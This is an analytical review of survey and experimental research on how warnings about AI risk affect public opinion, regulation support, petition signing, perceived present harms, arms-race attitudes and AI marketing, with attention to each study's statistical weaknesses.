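An experiment in the journal *Science Communication* tested how articles about nearer harms affect people's opinions. In May 2024 the researchers randomly assigned Americans to three groups. One read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI for health, work, public safety and education. Another read an equally long article on its dangers in the same areas. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI, which the other groups also saw.

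On seven-point scales, the negative article made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points worse, while the positive article made them 0.40 points better. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points (p = 0.008), but the positive article did not significantly reduce it. Brodeur and colleagues likewise found that negative texts about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulation.

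One flaw in the *Science Communication* experiment is that the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article. The control group ended with 1,330 people, the positive group with 829 and the negative group with 877. If the groups started at equal size, more than a third of the people given an article dropped out or were removed. Those who remained were probably more interested in AI. Comparing the two article groups avoids most of this problem, and their expectations of AI's effects differed by 1.2 points.

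These results show that reading about nearer harms can change opinions and raise support for regulation, but neither experiment included an article about extinction for comparison. An earlier experiment used a one-sentence warning of several dangers, including that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it and 58% among those who did not. The difference may be small because of the warning's content, or because one sentence gives a reader much less to think about than a 400-word article.

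### Changing minds and collecting signatures

Almost all of these studies measured opinions or intentions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the messages that best change opinions also produce the most action. They ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Participants talked with an AI system for about seven minutes. The system tried to persuade most of them to support a real petition on a subject such as animal welfare, facial recognition or child poverty. The control group talked about a neutral topic such as recycling.

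Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, which is a much stricter test than asking people whether they would sign.

In the first experiment, persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points and donations to the organisation by an average of £0.08. In the second, which tested eight persuasion strategies, they raised signing by 19.7 points and support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations.

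The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. A correlation of 1 would mean that opinion effects perfectly predicted signing effects, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship.

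Two of the eight strategies show the difference. One gave people facts about the issue, and the other let the AI combine all the techniques as it saw fit:

| Strategy | Effect on opinions | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the issue | Among the largest | +16.2 points, the smallest |
| All techniques combined | Not the largest | +23.7 points, the largest |

Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. People who felt they had learned more from a conversation also changed their opinions more, but they were no more likely to sign. In the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, evidence was what made a chatbot persuasive, so facts may be the best way to convince a sceptic that AI is dangerous, but not the best way to get a signature.

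Despite the number of participants, the correlations are uncertain, because the first compares only 15 versions and the second only eight. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from about −0.60 to 0.79, so a moderately strong link between changing opinions and producing action is still possible. The poor result for facts is better evidence that the two differ, since a similar pattern appeared in the first experiment. Factual conversations about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations in that experiment, compared with 0.07 for other persuasive conversations, but the effects on signing were about the same (12 and 13 points).

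Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. This analysis was exploratory, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who already opposes factory farming has little room to become more opposed and may only need to be asked to sign. Most Americans already favour AI regulation, so campaigners might get more signatures by asking these supporters to do something specific than by finding the most convincing description of the danger.

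The best approach may also depend on the action. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people. Emphasising social relevance worked best for getting people to share articles and petitions, while having them think about the future worked best across a range of other actions, such as donating, volunteering and driving less. If AI is similar, a message about jobs might get a petition shared more widely, while one about humanity's future might bring in more volunteers.

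None of the petitions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was about AI catastrophe. The researchers also paid people to talk with a chatbot, which few would do unpaid for a campaign. Signing a petition takes little effort, and a seven-minute conversation might be less effective at getting people to write to a legislator or join a protest.

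## Whether warnings of catastrophe backfire

A campaign can win attention and signatures and still do harm. A message backfires if it has the opposite of its intended effect, or a side effect that defeats its purpose. Critics have claimed that warnings of AI catastrophe backfire in four ways:

- They make people less worried about catastrophe.
- They distract people from AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses.
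- They increase support for racing rival countries to build powerful AI, or for using force against them.
- They advertise AI by making it sound extraordinarily powerful.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a warning could have one of these effects without the others. For example, a reader might become more afraid of AI, stay just as worried about job losses, and conclude that the United States must build superintelligent AI before China does.

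### Do dire warnings make people less worried?

An experiment by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, described in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, made the idea of backfire famous. Participants read a mock news article with a real quotation in which President Bush implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some versions added an official report's finding that there had been no such weapons. Conservatives who read this correction believed more strongly that Iraq had possessed the weapons than conservatives who didn't read it.

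The result has not held up well. Nyhan and Reifler ran that experiment in 2005, and when they tried again in 2006, the correction worked on conservatives, according to *Processing political misinformation*. That paper also found no such backfire in two experiments of its own. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood showed 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics. Poynter (2016) reported that only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and even that depended on its wording. After extending the work to 52 topics and more than 10,100 people, Wood and Porter concluded that the evidence for backfire was much weaker than earlier research had suggested.

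These experiments corrected political claims on which many people had already taken sides. Most people have no firm opinion to defend about whether AI could cause human extinction, so this kind of backfire seems even less likely.

Research on climate change is more relevant. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued that dire warnings about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that people protect this belief by doubting global warming. They tested the idea in two small experiments. The first measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world (Association for Psychological Science, *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*). The second had 45 participants (Scientific American, *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*). Half of them unscrambled sentences meant to strengthen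 the belief, such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others unscrambled sentences about justice failing. Everyone then answered questions about their scepticism.

Feinberg and Willer found that, among people with a strong belief in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism if they offered no solution and reduced it if they offered one. People with a weak belief in a just world showed neither effect. If people respond to warnings about AI risk in the same way, the warnings to avoid are those that present extinction as unstoppable.

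But these experiments were too small to establish such a complicated pattern. An experiment that splits 45 people into two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, four times the typical effect of choosing one message over another. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles and colleagues, including Feinberg, called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people.

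Both men also worked with Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) on a much larger project, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. They first ran five replication studies of three highly cited strategies and found limited evidence that these persuade people. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. Results this small are a reason to distrust any dramatic effect, whether persuasion or backfire, from a tiny study of climate messages.

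Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that, in an experiment with 59,000 people in 63 countries, dire messages increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12%, more than any other approach. People can share a message without becoming more worried, but they are unlikely to share one that has made them doubt the problem exists.

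The best direct evidence on AI is the Oxford master's study *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. It randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article focused on the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived existential risk the most, even though readers found it less credible. Of its readers, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to call it extremely low.

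With about 300 people per group, chance would rarely produce a gap of seven points. But the student who ran the study admits testing too many things without strong hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the articles could explain the differences in their effects. These problems matter less for the comparison with the control group, which showed that the frightening article clearly raised perceived risk.

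All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator. The hopeful one raised it slightly more than the others, but the difference was not significant. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

An average increase in concern could still hide a minority who became less worried. But in the 2016 experiment on Slate Star Codex readers, about the same share of people became less worried after reading the AI essays as after reading the placebo. Grace and Young found that people lowered their estimates of the danger after reading counterarguments, but this isn't evidence that warnings backfire, because the counterarguments gave them reasons to worry less.

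### Three experiments on distraction

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe reduce concern about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in three preregistered experiments with a total of 10,800 people from Prolific. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

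Each experiment had four groups. Three of them each read five headlines, with short opening texts, about one subject: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was how likely the outcome was within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows the effects of the existential-risk headlines:

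| Rating | Scale | Experiment | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
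| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The test needed such an effect, because headlines that nobody absorbed could not have distracted anyone. The size of the effect is less certain than the first two rows suggest. A five-point scale has four steps between its ends and a ten-point scale has nine, so a rise of 0.25 on the first corresponds to 0.56 on the second, but the actual rise on the ten-point scale was 0.31.

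Six of the seven results on immediate harms were positive. People in the third experiment thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They expected the impact of both to be about equally large.

### One hint of distraction among 69 hypotheses

The exception was the second experiment, in which the existential-risk headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points. On its own, this result would be fairly strong evidence that warnings about existential risk distract people from immediate harms.

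Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across three experiments (18, 27 and 24, respectively). Even if the headlines had no effects at all, three or four of the 69 tests would typically have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Preregistration shows how many tests the researchers must adjust for, but it doesn't prevent such false positives.

After adjustment, the p-value for the drop in impact was 0.051, just above the usual threshold. That alone is a poor reason to dismiss the drop, because p-values of 0.051 and 0.049 provide practically the same evidence. Adjustment also makes real effects harder to detect, which is a drawback when checking for an unwanted side effect. A better reason to doubt the drop is that the larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11.

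Half of the participants in the second experiment were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks. In the third experiment, everyone was American and rated all the statements. A simple average of the two effects is −0.16, so the headlines may have slightly reduced the perceived impact of immediate harms, but the evidence is weak and inconsistent.

### Finding no effect and showing there is none

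A non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect. In the third experiment, the p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to 0.40 for the effect on impact. A drop of 0.42 is very unlikely in that setting, but a drop of 0.1 is compatible with the data.

To show that distraction is negligible, researchers would have to choose the smallest drop that matters and show that the whole interval excludes drops that large or larger. The third experiment would just pass this test with a threshold of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but would fail with a threshold of 0.1 points, even though the measured effect was a rise. Hoes and Gilardi tested only whether effects differed from zero. Their results show that large distraction from reading a few headlines is unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

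The ratings may also miss part of what critics mean by distraction, because participants can rate every risk highly, while a voter who writes only one letter to a politician has to choose which risk to write about. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank risks and offered them a petition in some of the experiments, but their published test of distraction uses only the ratings. A method like MaxDiff, which forces people to choose between risks, would be a stricter test.

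The comparison with a group that read nothing also favors the warnings, because it leaves out the stories they might displace. A newspaper that prints five stories about extinction has less room for stories about bias or job losses. To measure the effect of losing those stories, researchers would have to compare readers of extinction headlines with readers of headlines about immediate harms. Even if extinction headlines don't reduce concern about bias, they may raise it less than headlines about bias would.

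In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present ones. The experiments support this well, at least for what individuals think shortly after reading.

### Competition for money and laws

Many critics worry more about institutions than about newspaper readers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, argued in 2023 that calling hypothetical existential harms more important than existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. Because legislators' time and foundations' money are limited, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, a subject that a few influential people take up can crowd out others.

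Experiments that show headlines to survey participants can't test whether discussing extinction takes policymakers' attention away from present harms. A senator may care as much as ever about biased hiring software and still use the only available hearing to discuss extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes people's concern from policy attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, and concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

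Events in 2023 offer some evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's other harms, because catastrophic AI risk suddenly became major news that spring. In October, President Biden's executive order on AI still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. But three of the four roundtables on risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers had said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with the other harms.

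The Ford Foundation also increased its grants to two groups that work on present harms. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. Without the alarm about extinction, these grants might have been even larger, or foundations might never have become so interested in AI, so the increases don't show what effect the alarm had. An informal analysis of Google searches has a similar problem. It found no clear effect of interest in existential risk on most searches about present harms, but that result depends on the assumption that the analysis accounted for everything else that affected both.

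*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the distraction argument into two premises: that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype about AI, and that those effects distract from present harms. Either premise can fail on its own. For example, more hype might lead to more scrutiny of present harms. The paper accepts that distraction is possible, for example if technology executives push for self-regulation instead of laws, or if people discuss only imaginary future systems and play down current harms.

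The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once argued that warnings of catastrophe distract from AI's present harms, but has since said he was wrong. He now thinks the warnings have distracted neither individuals nor the groups that influence policy. In his view, campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophic risk have often benefited from each other's work, although they rarely cooperate. His judgment is informed, but we can't observe what would have happened in 2023 without the extinction warnings.

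### Support for an arms race

A warning can make people want to slow AI down or to build it first, depending on what they think the danger is. If a superintelligent AI would obey whoever built it, people have good reason to fear that a rival will build one, but if nobody could control it, winning the race would protect no one. A text that conveys AI's power but not the difficulty of controlling it might therefore increase support for racing to build it.

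In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how Americans respond to different arguments about an AI arms race. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, all participants first read that analysts believed such a race was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

- A National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
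- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even at the risk of worsening the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even at the cost of some American advantages. Of the articles, only Musk's warning had a significant effect. It reduced agreement with military investment, by 27% according to GovAI, but did not significantly change support for cooperation.

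This is evidence against backfire, but it isn't strong. Three articles and two questions give six tests, so one false positive would not be surprising. Hawking's article contained a similar warning and had no clear effect, which makes the result for Musk's article harder to trust. The experiment split 2,000 people (the figure in GovAI's *Appendix C*) into four groups, so it could also have missed an effect smaller than about 0.18 standard deviations in either direction.

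The control group had also read about the arms race. If the news that China is investing billions in AI is enough on its own to make people want to keep up, it would have affected all four groups equally, and the experiment could not have detected that effect. The warnings were also about a war between countries, not an AI that escapes human control.

Many participants did not see racing and cooperation as opposites. Support for one was almost uncorrelated with support for the other (−0.05), and 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. Persuading people to support cooperation with China may therefore not reduce their support for an arms race.

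The Existential Risk Observatory's first set of surveys looked at military involvement in AI more directly. People gave higher estimates of extinction risk after seeing the news items, but the share who supported military involvement in AI development did not rise. The surveys had no control group, so something else in them could have hidden an increase, but the result gives no sign that fear led people to support military involvement.

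### Worried people who support military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots*, a large international survey, found a less reassuring pattern. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The researchers expected people who saw AI as riskier to be less supportive of these uses.

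After allowing for other attitudes and demographics, each additional point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI (95% interval 0.08 to 0.12). Perceived risk was also associated with more support for the fully autonomous weapon, the least popular use in every country.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may see AI as dangerous, expect other countries to develop it for military use anyway, and conclude that their own country needs it too. Or people who rate the risk as high may simply consider AI important, which makes them more likely to see a military use for it. Warnings would backfire only if the first explanation is right, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between the two.

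The relationship is also small. Someone who rated AI's risks three points higher than another person would be only 0.3 points more supportive of military AI. The relationship between perceived benefits and support was more than four times as strong. The risk scale combined existential threats with unemployment, loss of control over people's lives and the manipulation of voters, so the result isn't specifically about fear of extinction.

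### Would you authorise the strike?

Three very small experiments tested whether imagining a crisis makes people more or less inclined to cooperate. The first had 42 participants from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong. About half imagined being president of the United States and learning that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. In this scenario, China was about to give the AI control of its military, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike. Of the participants who read the scenario, 38% authorised the strike.

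Everyone estimated how likely four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China were over the next 100 years. The table shows the average answers:

| Event | No scenario | Crisis scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust joint pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
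| Most AI research moves into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

People who had read the scenario thought cooperation was more likely (p = 0.040 for the four questions together). But people can expect cooperation without wanting it. Someone could expect more treaties because a near-disaster would frighten governments into signing them, and still prefer that their own country win the race.

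In two follow-up experiments, Americans were asked what they wanted. In one, 39 participants were led through the question of whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, until most decided they would trust nobody. The other, with 40 participants, used a similar crisis scenario. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation, but with about 20 people per group, each experiment had a good chance of detecting only effects of around 0.9 standard deviations or larger.

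There was also little room for support to rise. Average agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI was already above 6 on a seven-point scale. One commenter pointed out that people would probably object to a single country having sole control of anything. Agreement that a joint international project would be better than a race averaged between 5.6 and 6.1.

In the crisis scenario, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike. If ten of each answered, chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.5% of the time, so the difference is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. The two groups hardly differed in their attitudes to cooperation, however. People may favour an international project in general and still choose force when they believe a rival is about to win.

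None of this shows that warnings about AI increase support for force. The scenario gave participants little time, a deceptive opponent and advisers who all wanted a strike. Many might have authorised the strike even if the secret weapon had been a new missile. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to give some participants the same crisis with a different weapon. They could also vary whether the Chinese AI obeys its makers or escapes their control, to test whether fear of a rival or fear of AI itself leads people to choose force.

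### Do warnings advertise AI?

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that companies worth so much need to be selling something very powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Customers may infer that such a technology can also handle routine tasks like answering emails.

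Warnings of catastrophe could backfire by increasing sales of AI and investment in it. For that to happen, the warnings must make people think AI is more powerful, that belief must make them more willing to buy AI or invest in it, and the gain must exceed the loss from customers and investors the warnings frighten away.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give some support to the first step, because extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. But causing a disaster and doing office work well are different abilities, and nobody appears to have tested whether people infer one from the other.

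There is even less evidence for the other two steps. Serazio notes that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation for such a sequence: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and rapid development then made people more worried. Investors could see what the product did and how many people used it, so they didn't need a warning of extinction to find it impressive.

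Companies' own behaviour is mixed evidence. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, so companies seem to prefer reassuring messages when they pay for advertising. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* also finds that companies worry about immediate harms damaging their brands, and that OpenAI tried to restrict discussion of all kinds of harm. These findings are hard to reconcile with a deliberate plan to advertise through fear, but Serazio's argument doesn't require a plan, because warnings could help sales even if the people who give them want the opposite.

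The evidence on public opinion suggests the opposite. The Doomsday packet in Hou and colleagues' experiment made readers less inclined to agree that AI is good for society, and presumably less keen to buy it. But a company could lose some public goodwill and still gain from investors who believe it is building the most powerful technology in history.

A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could show managers or investors a description of an AI company, add a warning of extinction for one randomly chosen group, and ask how much they would pay for its product or invest in its shares. A third group should read that the technology is extremely powerful but not that it is dangerous, to separate the effect of the danger from the effect of the power. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

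Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment also measured how powerful people thought AI was. Their article doesn't report the result, but their data are online, so anyone could check whether the extinction headlines made people think AI was more powerful. Even a clear rise would support only the first step of the advertising argument, because a person can believe that AI is very powerful and still want nothing to do with it.
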